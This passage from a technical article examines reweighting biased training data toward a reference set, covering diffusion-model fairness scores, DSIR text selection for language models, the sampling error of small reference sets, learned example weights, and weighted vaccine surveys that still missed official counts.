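| Both sets, unweighted | 12.99 | 7.35 | 15.20 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| Both sets, ordinary weights | 15.79 | 4.28 | 20.44 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Both sets, noise-dependent method | 11.51 | 4.06 | 14.46 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

The CIFAR sets contained 10,000 biased images, so 500 reference images were 5% of that number. At that size, ordinary weights gave worse scores than no weights and only slightly better scores than training on the reference set alone. On CIFAR-10, generators trained with ordinary weights produced many nearly identical images. With 5,000 reference images, ordinary weights did better than no weights on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. On CIFAR-100, they did worse than no weights at every reference size.

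The noise-dependent method had the best score in every test, but its advantage over unweighted training was sometimes small, as with 500 reference images on CIFAR-100. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues measured FID repeatedly during training and kept the version of each model with the best result. To do this they used 50,000 balanced CIFAR images, which a user with only 500 reference images would not have. They did this for all four methods, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

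Most of the improvement came from correcting the training target. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the researchers used only one of the method's two parts.

| Parts used | 500 reference images | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.99 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Noise-dependent weights only | 13.27 | 8.26 | 7.28 |
| Correction only | 11.62 | 5.43 | 4.14 |
| Both | 11.51 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

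The weights alone made almost no difference, as expected from the example of the blended face. The correction alone did about as well as both parts together, and slightly better with 2,500 reference images. The method still needs the density ratio to calculate the correction, so its success is better evidence for density-ratio estimation than for reweighting.

A user can also leave training unchanged and apply the correction while generating images. On CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, this method gave an FID of 12.55, or 12.15 after tuning the correction's strength. It did better than unweighted training but worse than correcting the target during training. It also increased the time to generate 50,000 images from 7.5 minutes to 21. Correcting the target made each training step about 30% slower than ordinary weighting but did not slow down generation.

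Kim and colleagues also cast doubt on how far the GAN results carry over to smaller reference sets. They used code from Choi and colleagues to train GANs on the biased CIFAR-10 set. With 500 reference images, the FID was 260 with ordinary weights and 42 without weights. With 5,000, it was 50 with weights and 34 without. The earlier CelebA experiments had used at least 3,000 reference images, all of them faces, whereas the CIFAR-10 GANs had to learn ten kinds of object.

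### What the scores can hide

FID combines image quality, variety and group shares in one number, so a good score doesn't guarantee balanced groups. The clearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' test using CelebA's natural skew instead of an artificial one. The biased set was CelebA's training set of 162,770 photographs, 46.5% of which show women without black hair. The reference set had 8,140 photographs from a collection with four equal groups. The last column shows the gap, calculated with the formula given earlier.

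| Training method | FID | Women without black hair | Men without black hair | Women with black hair | Men with black hair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set only, unweighted | 3.55 | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.245 |
| Both sets, ordinary weights | 2.43 | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.148 |
| Both sets, noise-dependent method | 2.40 | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.091 |
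| Reference set only | 2.82 | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.083 |

Ordinary weights reduced the gap by 40% and the noise-dependent method reduced it by 63%, but their FID scores were almost the same. Training on the reference set alone gave the smallest gap but a worse FID than either method. Even with thousands of reference images, no method reached 25% for every group.

Choi and colleagues warned that FID can favour models trained on more data with little or no correction, even when the comparison set is balanced. The CIFAR-10 results with 500 reference images fit this warning, since the unweighted model had a better FID than the one with ordinary weights, although its output was more skewed. This is a reason to look at group shares and FID separately.

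Group shares can also be mismeasured, because a classifier has to estimate them from the generated images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs and compared the results with a classifier's. For one GAN, the labellers found 64.2% women and the classifier found 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%, even though the classifier was about 97% accurate.

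The classifier recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. If p is the true share of women, the expected measurement is

0.947 × p + 0.017 × (1 − p) = 0.017 + 0.93 × p

Solving for p corrects the error. A measurement of 61.0% gives (0.610 − 0.017)/0.93 = 63.8%, close to the labellers' figure. The same calculation recovers the share of influenza patients from an imperfect test. If this classifier measures a generator's output as 50% women, the corrected share is 51.9%.

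Teo and colleagues argue that such errors cast doubt on earlier results. They calculate that Choi and colleagues' weights improved gender fairness by only 2.35% in relative terms, less than the measurement error of 4.98%. The 2.35% improvement is not directly comparable to the 49.3% reduction because the two were calculated differently.

The objection is sound for small differences from perfect balance but weaker for comparisons between generators. If the classifier makes the same errors on both, the constant 0.017 cancels, and the measured difference is 93% of the true one. The classifier would then slightly understate the effect of weighting but could not create an effect where none exists. The constant also cancels when a user measures the reference images with the same classifier instead of assuming that exactly half of them show women.

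This defence fails if the classifier's error rates depend on the generator, for instance because one generator draws men's faces less clearly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may have blind spots on generated images, and suggest that people check the results. The risk is larger for their four groups, where the classifier was only about 88% accurate.

Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, still score their method by the same distance between group shares, with equal shares as the target. Their method needs neither retraining nor a reference set. It sorts a model's images into clusters and steers new images towards a more even spread over them, so the clusters define what counts as balanced.

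### Prompts and sampling settings

A single group share is not enough to judge a text-to-image generator, because the share depends on the prompt. Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that differed only in a neutral phrase. Women made up 22.6% of the faces for "one person" and 54.8% for "a person". Checking whether reweighting worked therefore requires many prompts, including different wordings of the same request.

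In a first attempt to correct such a model, Kim and colleagues used about 50 reference images to adjust Stable Diffusion for the prompt "nurse". The original model had produced only women in their examples. The adjusted model produced some male nurses, but they did not report what share of the images showed men.

The settings used to generate images also affect bias, even with the same trained model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied the number of steps from noise to image, the amount of fresh noise added along the way, and the guidance scale. Guidance calculates one score with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This makes images match the prompt more closely but also pushes them towards the most typical example of a category.

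Researchers trained models on handwritten digits whose background colours usually matched the digit, and on faces where most young people were women and most old people were men. The models reproduced these associations less often than they occurred in the training data when guidance was low and steps were few, and more often when guidance was high. So settings chosen after training partly determined whether a model seemed to reduce or amplify the bias in its training set.

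In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the stereotyped share of portraits of "a lawyer" rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the exceptions fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. A score for image quality soon stopped improving, but the bias kept growing. Roos and colleagues suggest that the errors made with few steps lead the model to produce rarer images, but they did not test this directly.

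A fair comparison between a weighted and an unweighted generator has to use the same settings for both, as Kim and colleagues did. Even a model trained with exact weights could produce skewed images if a user later raises the guidance scale. Roos and colleagues found that changing the settings could reduce the bias but not eliminate it, so it can't replace correcting the training.

### Selecting text for language models

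Developers of language models usually have more text than they can afford to train on, so they select some of it instead of weighting all of it. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, made this selection with density ratios. Their method, DSIR, starts from a large raw collection and a smaller target collection, which plays the part of the reference set. It then works in three steps:

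1. Count the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each text, sorting them into 10,000 numbered buckets. Calculate how often each bucket occurs in the target collection and in the raw one.
2. Give each raw text a weight by multiplying the ratios of these two frequencies over all its words and pairs.
3. Draw the required number of texts at random, with chances that depend on the weights, and never draw the same text twice.

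If z_j is the number of times bucket j occurs in a text, the weight is

w = Π_j (frequency of j in the target / frequency of j in the raw collection)^(z_j)

As with other long sequences, this product can become very large. A text of 128 words has 128 words and 127 adjacent pairs, or 255 in total. If each were 5% more frequent in the target, the weight would be 1.05^255, or about 250,000. Drawing each text at most once stops a few such texts from filling the training set, but the selection then matches the target less exactly.

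Counting is also fast. DSIR selected 100 million texts from the Pile, a public collection of 1.6 billion, in 4.5 hours on one computer with 96 processor cores. The usual alternative, which OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3, was to train a classifier to recognise text like Wikipedia and books, then keep texts that scored above a partly random threshold. This selects texts that individually resemble the target, but it doesn't ensure that the selection as a whole has the target's distribution.

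Xie and colleagues compared the methods in two settings. In one, they continued training an existing model on text selected for each of eight specialised tasks, such as classifying biomedical papers or news. In the other, they trained new models on text selected to resemble Wikipedia and books, then tested them on GLUE, a set of general language tasks.

| Selection method | Average score on eight specialised tasks | Average score on GLUE |
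|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 80.25 |
| Classifier with a partly random threshold | 82.88 | 79.85 |
| Highest classifier scores | 83.65 | 81.47 |
| DSIR | 83.76 | 82.30 |

DSIR did best on average, but on the specialised tasks it beat selecting the text with the highest classifier scores by only 0.11 points, far less than the variation between runs on some tasks. Selecting text for the wrong task lowered the average score by 6% in the worst pairings, so the choice of target mattered more than the choice among the better methods. Turning classifier probabilities into weights, as in the image experiments, gave scores about 0.6 points lower than counting did.

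Later work has kept the same basic approach. *Target-Aware Language Modeling via Granular Data Sampling* (2024) adapts the vocabulary to the target collection before counting, so that the collection's specialised terms can become single units. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) uses DSIR and random selection as baselines.

Better task scores do not show whether such methods reduce social bias. Xie and colleagues warn that DSIR could amplify biases in the target text. They also suggest that a suitable target could make a model fairer, for example by adding text about underrepresented groups. Their main experiments did not test either possibility.

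There is a reason to doubt that word counts are enough. Suppose a raw collection and a target collection each consist of 100 short sentences:

| Sentence | Raw collection | Target collection |
|---|---|---|
| He is an engineer | 40 | 25 |
| She is an engineer | 10 | 25 |
| He is a nurse | 10 | 25 |
| She is a nurse | 40 | 25 |

Every word and every pair of neighbouring words is equally frequent in both collections. DSIR would therefore give all the sentences a weight of 1, and 80% of the engineers would still be men. Raking has the same limitation. Comparing word and pair frequencies would not reveal the problem either.

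Features from a neural network could capture such associations. Xie and colleagues tried neural features in DSIR and found that they did no better on GLUE than word counts and took much more computation. But GLUE measures general language ability, so neural features might still reduce stereotypes more than word counts do.

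## What happens when the reference sample is small?

Chance errors in a small reference sample carry over into the weights. Adding more biased training data doesn't remove them, because that data shows what the members of each group look like but not how common each group should be. That information comes only from the reference set.

### The error that more training data cannot remove

Suppose the reference set in the face example had 100 faces instead of 1,000, drawn from a distribution that is half men. The men's share of the sample has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a sample with 44 men would not be unusual. Each man in the training set would then get a weight of 4.4 instead of 5, and men would make up 44% of the weighted set, even if the training set had ten million faces.

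The table shows how this affects the estimated average loss of the earlier model, which has an average loss of 0.2 on women and 0.6 on men. Individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each gender.

| Training faces | Reference faces | Error from the training set | Error from the reference set | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
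| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Using a hundred times more training faces lowers the total error by about 5%, while using ten times more reference faces lowers it by more than half. The training set still helps, because measuring the loss on the 100 reference faces alone would give an error of 0.045.

Relative to group size, the errors are largest for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the target, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of containing none of its members. A user who weights by group then gives every member of that group in the training set a weight of zero. In another 14% of samples, the group has four or more members, so its weight is at least twice what it should be. With ten such groups, 77% of samples have no members from at least one of them. To estimate a 2% share with the same relative precision that 100 faces give for the men's share, the user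 would need 4,900 faces.

The limit also applies to weights that come from a classifier's confusion matrix under label shift. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived an upper bound on the error of these weights, and one term of the bound shrinks only as the reference set grows, in proportion to 1/√m for m reference examples. Weights for individual images are even harder to estimate, because a classifier trained with few reference images easily becomes overconfident, as probably happened in the CIFAR-10 tests with 500 reference images.

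### Fitting the target and the weights together

Chen (2026), in *On efficiency gains via augmenting a tiny sample*, studied whether a huge biased sample can ever make up for a tiny one from the target. It can for some properties of the target, but not with ordinary weights. Take m reference examples and n training examples, and let O(x) be the odds that an example x from the pooled sets came from the training set. The classifier formula given earlier can then be written as

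p_ref(x) = (n/m) × p_bias(x) / O(x)

which is known as Tukey's factorisation. The weighted method estimates O(x), gives each training example a weight proportional to 1/O(x), and fits a model of the target to the weighted data.

Most of the error comes from estimating the odds, since the final fit averages over thousands of examples and adds little. Estimating the odds means comparing two samples, so the smaller one limits the precision. For example, the difference between the averages of m reference examples and n training examples has a variance of σ²/m + σ²/n. With m = 50, raising n from 5,000 to 5 million lowers this only from 0.0202σ² to 0.0200σ². A mistake in the fitted odds also affects all the weights together, so averaging over more training examples doesn't cancel it. The error of the weighted estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, however large n is.

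In Chen's main example, 50 reference values come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the log-odds are a straight line, α + 2x. The 5,000 training values then follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and the same variance. Chen compares the weighted method with one that estimates the mean μ, the variance σ² and the odds parameters α and β all at once. It maximises the sum, over all 5,050 values, of

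log φ(x; μ, σ²) + a × (α + βx) − log(1 + e^(α + μβ + β²σ²/2))

Here φ is the density of the bell curve, and a is 1 for training values and 0 for reference values. In 1,000 simulations, the mean squared error of the estimated variance was nearly 100 times smaller with joint fitting than with weighting. The estimate of the mean improved only slightly.

The reason is that multiplying a bell curve by e^(βx) moves it sideways without changing its width. The training values have a mean of μ + βσ² and a variance of σ², so the variance can be estimated from them directly. But if σ² = 1, a training mean of 2 could result from μ = 0 and β = 2, or from μ = 1 and β = 1, and only the 50 reference values can distinguish these cases. In Chen's large-sample formula, the jointly estimated mean has a variance of σ²/m, the same as if it were estimated from the reference values alone.

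Something similar can happen with yes-or-no traits. If selection into the training set depends on each trait separately, with no extra effect from combinations, the traits are associated in the same way in both sets. We can then estimate these associations precisely from the large set. Raking makes the same assumption about selection. Chen simulated two traits with 200 reference examples. Raising the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 examples cut the joint method's error to about a fifth and left the weighted method's error unchanged.

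These gains require correct models of both the target and the odds. The odds model must also leave out whatever the user wants to measure precisely. Chen tested this with five measurements, 100 reference examples and 10,000 training examples. For a difference between two means that had no influence on selection, the mean squared error was 0.031 with weighting and 0.018 with joint fitting. It fell to 0.0002 when the odds model correctly excluded that difference. For another combination of means, an odds model with the wrong restriction raised the error to 0.98, compared with 0.083 for weighting.

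If the target is flat with sharp edges instead of bell-shaped, the tilt changes its width as well, and joint fitting loses its special advantage for the variance. A user who still assumes a bell curve will also get the odds wrong, whereas the weighted method estimates the odds without any model of the target. Chen therefore recommends joint fitting only to users who trust their model of the target. The paper outlines how to train neural networks this way but does not test it.

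Weights help more when the user makes no assumption about the target's shape. The error of a smoothed histogram of the m reference examples alone shrinks as m^(−2/5) for one variable and only as m^(−1/7) for ten. Weighting a large training sample improves the rate to m^(−1/2) if a simple odds model is correct. For ten variables and 100 reference examples, reaching that error takes roughly ten million training examples, ignoring constants. The training sample can supply the detailed shape, but the number of reference examples still limits the precision.

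### What the alternatives need

Other remedies replace the missing reference data with outside information or with an assumption.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known population shares | Group labels in the training set and shares from a source such as a census | Corrects only the recorded groups |
| Coarser groups | Small groups that are similar enough to merge | Keeps the skew inside each merged group |
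| Reference set alone | Every variable and label the model needs | Too few examples for a complicated model |
| Doubly robust correction | Covariate shift, and an unweighted model that is already fairly good | Helps little if the unweighted model is poor |
| Correcting imperfect labels | Trusted labels for a random part of the large set | Does not correct who or what is in the set |

When the groups' target shares are already known, using them is the best remedy because it removes the sampling error from the weights. Merging groups can leave a small group underrepresented. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the target but only 0.5% of the training set, and the user merges it with a neighbouring group that makes up 8% of the target and 9.5% of the training set. The merged group makes up 10% of both, so its weight is 1 and the small group stays at 0.5% of the training set after reweighting.

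Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate towards those of the other groups, most strongly where data are scarce. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compares estimators for small samples. Among those that used only the sample, partial pooling did best at every sample size, and at 50 responses it beat the next best by 1.45 points. This supports using it to estimate group shares or outcomes, though the comparison did not involve training a model with weights.

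*Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction* (Reddi, Póczos and Smola, 2015) first trains an unweighted model because its variance is low. It then estimates the weights and trains again with them, penalising any move away from the first model. For a decision tree that predicts a number, the second stage is a small weighted tree that predicts the first tree's errors. This limits the damage that noisy weights can do when the unweighted model is already good, but the weights can still improve a model that is somewhat wrong.

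Reddi and colleagues tested this on 20 datasets, with artificial shifts strong enough to reduce the effective sample size to less than a third of the training set. Weighting alone gave a higher error than no weighting on seven datasets, and lowered the error by only about 1% on average. The doubly robust method lowered it by about 5% on average and beat no weighting on 18 datasets. They say they never found it worse than the unweighted solution, but its error was 3% higher on the other two datasets, although the difference is within the noise for one of them. These tests mainly concern variance from very unequal weights, so they are only indirect evidence about small reference sets.

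When the large set has the right examples but unreliable labels, a few trusted labels can correct the rest. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, train image generators on judgements about which of two pictures people prefer. A machine labels all the pairs and people label a random few. The training loss is

average over all pairs of loss(machine label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [loss(human label) − loss(machine label)]

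The second average estimates the error from the machine labels and removes it, so the total is correct on average however bad those labels are. Suppose the machine prefers the first picture in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 100 pairs that people also label, it prefers the first picture in 70 and people do in 55, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 15% = 55%. If the machine chose the first picture in every pair where it disagreed with people, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 5 for the human labels alone. If the machine disagreed with people on only 2% of pairs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. The size of the trusted set still limits the precision, but good machine labels make the error much smaller for a set of the same size.

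In their experiments, Pham and colleagues used a quarter of the human labels and came close to the results of full human labelling. The correction can be noisy, because the method multiplies each disagreement by the total number of pairs divided by the number of pairs people labelled. In the example, one careless human label would count 100 times.

### Learning the weights from a small clean set

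A user with a small labelled reference set can also skip density ratios and look for weights that make the model do well on that set. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, do this at every training step:

1. Take a batch of training examples and a batch of clean reference examples.
2. For each training example, calculate its gradient, which shows how that example alone would change the network. Calculate the average gradient of the clean examples as well.
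3. Give the training example a weight in proportion to the product of the two gradients, or zero if they point in opposing directions.
4. Scale the weights to add up to 1, update the network with them, and repeat.

A mislabelled picture usually moves the network's parameters in the wrong direction and gets a weight of zero. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Ren and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. In one test, the wrong labels were random and the clean set had 1,000 images. In the other, all the wrong labels named the same class and the clean set had 100 images. The two tests used different networks, so the table's columns are not directly comparable.

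| Training method | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Accuracy, wrong labels all in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 46.6% | 15.9% |
| Noisy images, equal weights | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| The same, then further training on the clean images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Noisy images, random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Learned weights did best in both tests, but random weights did almost as well when the wrong labels were random. Much of the improvement in that test therefore came from making the network less able to memorise. The test in the second column is better evidence that the clean images helped.

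The clean set could be tiny. When the wrong labels all named one class, using only 15 clean images lowered accuracy by about 2%, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement. Further training on the clean images needed about 1,000 of them to match reweighting. This is consistent with the limit on estimating shares, because the main clean sets had equal numbers from every class by design, so their shares had no sampling error. Telling right labels from wrong ones is also a coarser task than estimating how common each group is.

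Learned weights can stop working late in training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that training passes through three phases, though only for very wide networks and under strong assumptions about how similar the images in each class are. First, the weights of mislabelled examples fall to zero. They then stay there while the network learns the clean reference set. In the third phase, the network fits that set almost perfectly, so its errors on the set no longer provide a signal, and mislabelled examples can regain some weight. In a test with handwritten digits, their weights slowly drifted up from zero. Stopping training or freezing the weights when the third phase begins is a sensible precaution.

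Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned weights on a larger scale in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, on 155,577 human comparisons. They calculated how each weight affects the result of a long stretch of training, rather than looking only one step ahead. With a reference set of 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and code, the weights lowered the loss on separate test comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557.

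With 3,000 expert-level comparisons as the reference set, the first few weight updates improved the test loss, but later ones overfitted the reference set. The overfitting is unsurprising because there were about 52 adjustable weights for every reference comparison. A simpler rule that calculates each weight from the text, with 4,609 parameters in total, did about as well in tests on science and code. Fewer parameters should reduce overfitting, but Driss and colleagues did not test the simpler rule on the expert-level comparisons.

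They also tested three ways to use a limited supply of science and code comparisons: adding all of them to the training set, using all of them to learn weights, or using 250 to learn weights and training on the rest. The third option gave the lowest test loss for every supply size they tried. A reference set can therefore be more useful when a small part of it sets the weights and the rest goes into training.

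### Using the same examples twice

A user should not set the weights, tune the model and test it on the same reference examples. If 44 of the 100 reference faces happen to be men, the reweighted training set will also be 44% men. It will match those 100 faces perfectly, so the user needs new reference faces to detect the sampling error.

Tuning on a small reference sample also exaggerates the chosen model's accuracy. Suppose a user compares 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 100 reference examples. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so if the errors are independent, the best score will be about 87% on average. The models' errors usually overlap, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

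Correcting machine labels fails in a similar way. Pham and colleagues warn against "double-dipping", or fitting the machine labeller to the same human labels later used to correct it. The labeller's output then matches the human labels on those pairs, so the measured error shrinks towards zero even though the labeller still makes mistakes on the other pairs.

Driss and colleagues used separate sets for learning the weights, deciding when to stop (100 examples) and testing. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses a similar split, with 5,000 training images, 5,000 clean ones for learning the weights, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. But a user with that many clean images has little need for the noisy ones. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that much of the literature uses training and clean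 sets of about the same size, and instead tests with 100 clean images and 5,000 noisy ones.

Splitting a small reference set also makes the estimates from each part less precise. An estimate of the men's share from a third of 100 faces would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Cross-validation wastes less data, but in each round the user has to set the weights and tune the model without the examples held out for testing.

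### Reference only, weighted or unweighted?

The choice depends on how large the bias is compared with the chance error in the reference set. In the face example, leaving the training set unweighted gives an error equal to the difference between its share of men and the target's 50%. Weighting replaces that error with the standard error of the reference share, so it is better on average if

m > 0.5 × 0.5 / (difference in shares)²

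Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give a more cautious rule for label shift, based on their upper limit for the model's error. Apart from logarithmic factors, it recommends full weighting if

m ≥ 1 / [θ² × (σ − 1/√n)²]

and no weighting otherwise. Here θ² is the sum of the squared differences between each group's weight and 1, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is close to zero when the classifier can't tell the groups apart. For a perfect gender classifier, σ is the smaller gender's share of the training set.

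The table applies both rules to 10,000 training faces. The last column gives the effective sample size. When m reaches this size, the reference set alone estimates an average loss as precisely as the weighted training set does.

| Men's share of the training set | Reference faces needed for weighting to beat no weighting | Reference faces needed under the cautious rule | Reference faces needed to do without the training set |
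|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 3,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 73 | 9,600 |
| 45% | 100 | 251 | 9,900 |
| 49% | 2,500 | about 5,400 | about 10,000 |

With 100 reference faces, a user should weight a training set that has 10% men and leave one with 49% unweighted. At 45%, the two errors are equal. Near that point, partial weights 1 + λ(w − 1) do better than either extreme. A rough choice is

λ = 1 − (standard error / observed difference in shares)²

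or zero if this is negative. If the training set has 40% men and 50 of the 100 reference faces are men, λ = 1 − (5/10)² = 0.75, and men make up 47.5% of the weighted set. In image tests with few target examples, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that partial weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and none.

The last column assumes that the reference set records everything the model needs, and it covers only the estimation of a single average. Training a face generator takes far more examples than estimating an average, as Choi and colleagues found when they trained models on only the reference set and those models failed.

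If the relation between input and outcome differs between the sets, using the reference set alone may be better, whatever its size. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) gives an example where the relation in the biased set is reversed and half as strong. Once the biased set has more than two thirds of the total weight, every decision becomes wrong. If the sets are simply pooled, with 50 examples in the reference set, this happens when the biased set has just over 100.

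With more than two groups, the user should check each one separately. If a group has only ten reference members, its weight is typically off by about 30%, even if the larger groups' weights are accurate. Such groups need partial weights, outside information about their share, or more reference examples.

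## What happens when the reference sample is itself unrepresentative?

Reweighting to an unrepresentative reference set passes that set's faults on to the model. Exact weights w(x) turn the biased training distribution p_bias(x) into the reference distribution, w(x) × p_bias(x) = p_ref(x). If p_ref differs from the target distribution p_target, the weighted training set therefore differs from p_target in the same way, even with exact weights.

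Weighting can still help if the reference set is closer to the target than the training set is. Suppose the user wants equal numbers of women and men, but 70% of the reference faces are women.

| Women in the training set | Weight for a woman | Weight for a man | Women after weighting | Error before | Error after | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | 3 | 70% | 40 points | 20 points | 69% |
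| 60% | 1.17 | 0.75 | 70% | 10 points | 20 points | 96% |

Weighting halves the error with the 90% training set but doubles it with the 60% set. Men are already too rare in the 60% set, and the weights make them count even less. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem, because both weighted sets match the reference set perfectly and the harmful correction has the higher effective sample size.

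A larger reference set drawn the same way reduces random error but not bias. With 100 reference faces, the 95% range for the share of women is about 61% to 79%, and with 10,000 it is 69% to 71%. The typical total error, which combines bias and chance, falls only from 20.5 percentage points to 20.0.

Partial weights can do better than full ones if the training set and the reference set err on opposite sides of the target. Suppose the target is 50% women, the training set has 90%, and the reference set has 40%. Weights that move the training set four fifths of the way to the reference set give 50%. But a user who knew the target could set the shares directly.

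### Three kinds of fault

The simplest problem is a reference set with the wrong group shares, as in the table. A user who learns the correct shares from another source can weight the reference set before using it. In this example, each woman would get a weight of 0.71 and each man a weight of 1.67.

Selection into a reference set can also depend on a trait nobody recorded. In the earlier health study, smokers were less likely than others to volunteer. If the reference set also consists of volunteers, and smokers were just as reluctant to join it, both sets underrepresent smokers to the same degree. Reweighting then changes nothing, and the study still underestimates the disease rate.

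Comparing the two sets cannot reveal either of these faults. The weight the user really needs is

p_target(x) / p_bias(x) = [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] × [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)]

The two samples contain information about the first factor only. A reference set with 70% women could be a faithful sample of a population with 70% women or a skewed sample of one with 50%, and the data would look the same. Better classifiers and more examples from the same sources don't help tell these cases apart. The user needs outside evidence, such as an official count or a record of how people entered the reference set. Chiolero stresses that calculating weights requires a clear understanding of how people were selected and recruited.

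Artefacts are differences in how the two sets were produced, such as the camera, file compression or question wording. Suppose one studio camera took all the reference faces in the original example, but only 5% of the 10,000 training faces (450 women and 50 men). Exact weights for whole images would be 11.1 for each of these women, 100 for each of these men and zero for the other 9,500 people. The effective sample size would fall from 3,600 to 180. These weights correctly reproduce the reference set, including its camera, but the user only wanted to correct the gender shares.

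An imperfect classifier can do worse, because traces of a camera may be easier to recognise than gender. A classifier that learned only the camera would be right 97.5% of the time on balanced data. It would give each of the 500 studio photographs a weight of 20, so men would still make up 10% of the weighted set.

Unlike the other two faults, an artefact leaves signs in the comparison. The classifier's accuracy of 97.5% is far above the 70% it could reach from gender alone, and the largest weights all fall on studio photographs. Somebody still has to look at those photographs and decide whether the model should learn the difference. The user can then crop, resize and compress both sets in the same way, or give the classifier features that don't depend on the camera. van Alten and colleagues took a similar precaution with UK Biobank, using only questions that the biobank and the census had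 asked in the same or similar words and sorting the answers into common categories.

### Weighted surveys that were still wrong

Users can rarely check a reference set against the truth. The COVID-19 vaccine surveys mentioned earlier are an exception, because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three weighted surveys with the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

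| Survey | Typical number of responses | Main weighting variables | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). Part of the error came from having the wrong proportions of some groups in the sample. In one wave, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated.

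The Household Pulse, run by the Census Bureau, is the more worrying case for anyone choosing a reference set. Weighting raised the share of people with a high-school education from 14% to the correct 39%, but the survey still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 points. The less educated people who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and rural residence, which the survey didn't weight by, contributed to the error.

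Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. Axios–Ipsos recruits its panel by post and gives internet access to members who lack it. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves using only age and gender, the overestimate was 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook at the time. But small surveys are not automatically better. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys missed the CDC's figure.

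A formula shows why so many responses helped so little. For an unweighted average,

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcome and whether the data include that person. With about 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and σ = 0.5, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 points.

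Under Kish's formula, 250,000 weighted Facebook responses had an effective sample size of about 170,000. Bradley and colleagues used a different measure of effective sample size, which accounts for bias as well as variance, and got a figure below 10 for April 2021. This is plausible, since an estimate from a random sample of nine people is typically off by about 17 points when the true share is 53%.

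*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found similar errors in India. A weighted survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 points, while a smaller survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14.

von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared German surveys with official figures and found a median error of 9.8 points among 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59. In the 23 surveys that allowed a comparison, weights meant to correct the sample's composition improved 18 estimates, but lowered the average error only from 11 points to 9. Some of the rest may come from unvaccinated people who said they were vaccinated. No weight can correct that, because the data record them as vaccinated. The official count may also have been somewhat low, which would exaggerate the surveys' errors.

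### Volunteers weighted to a census or a survey

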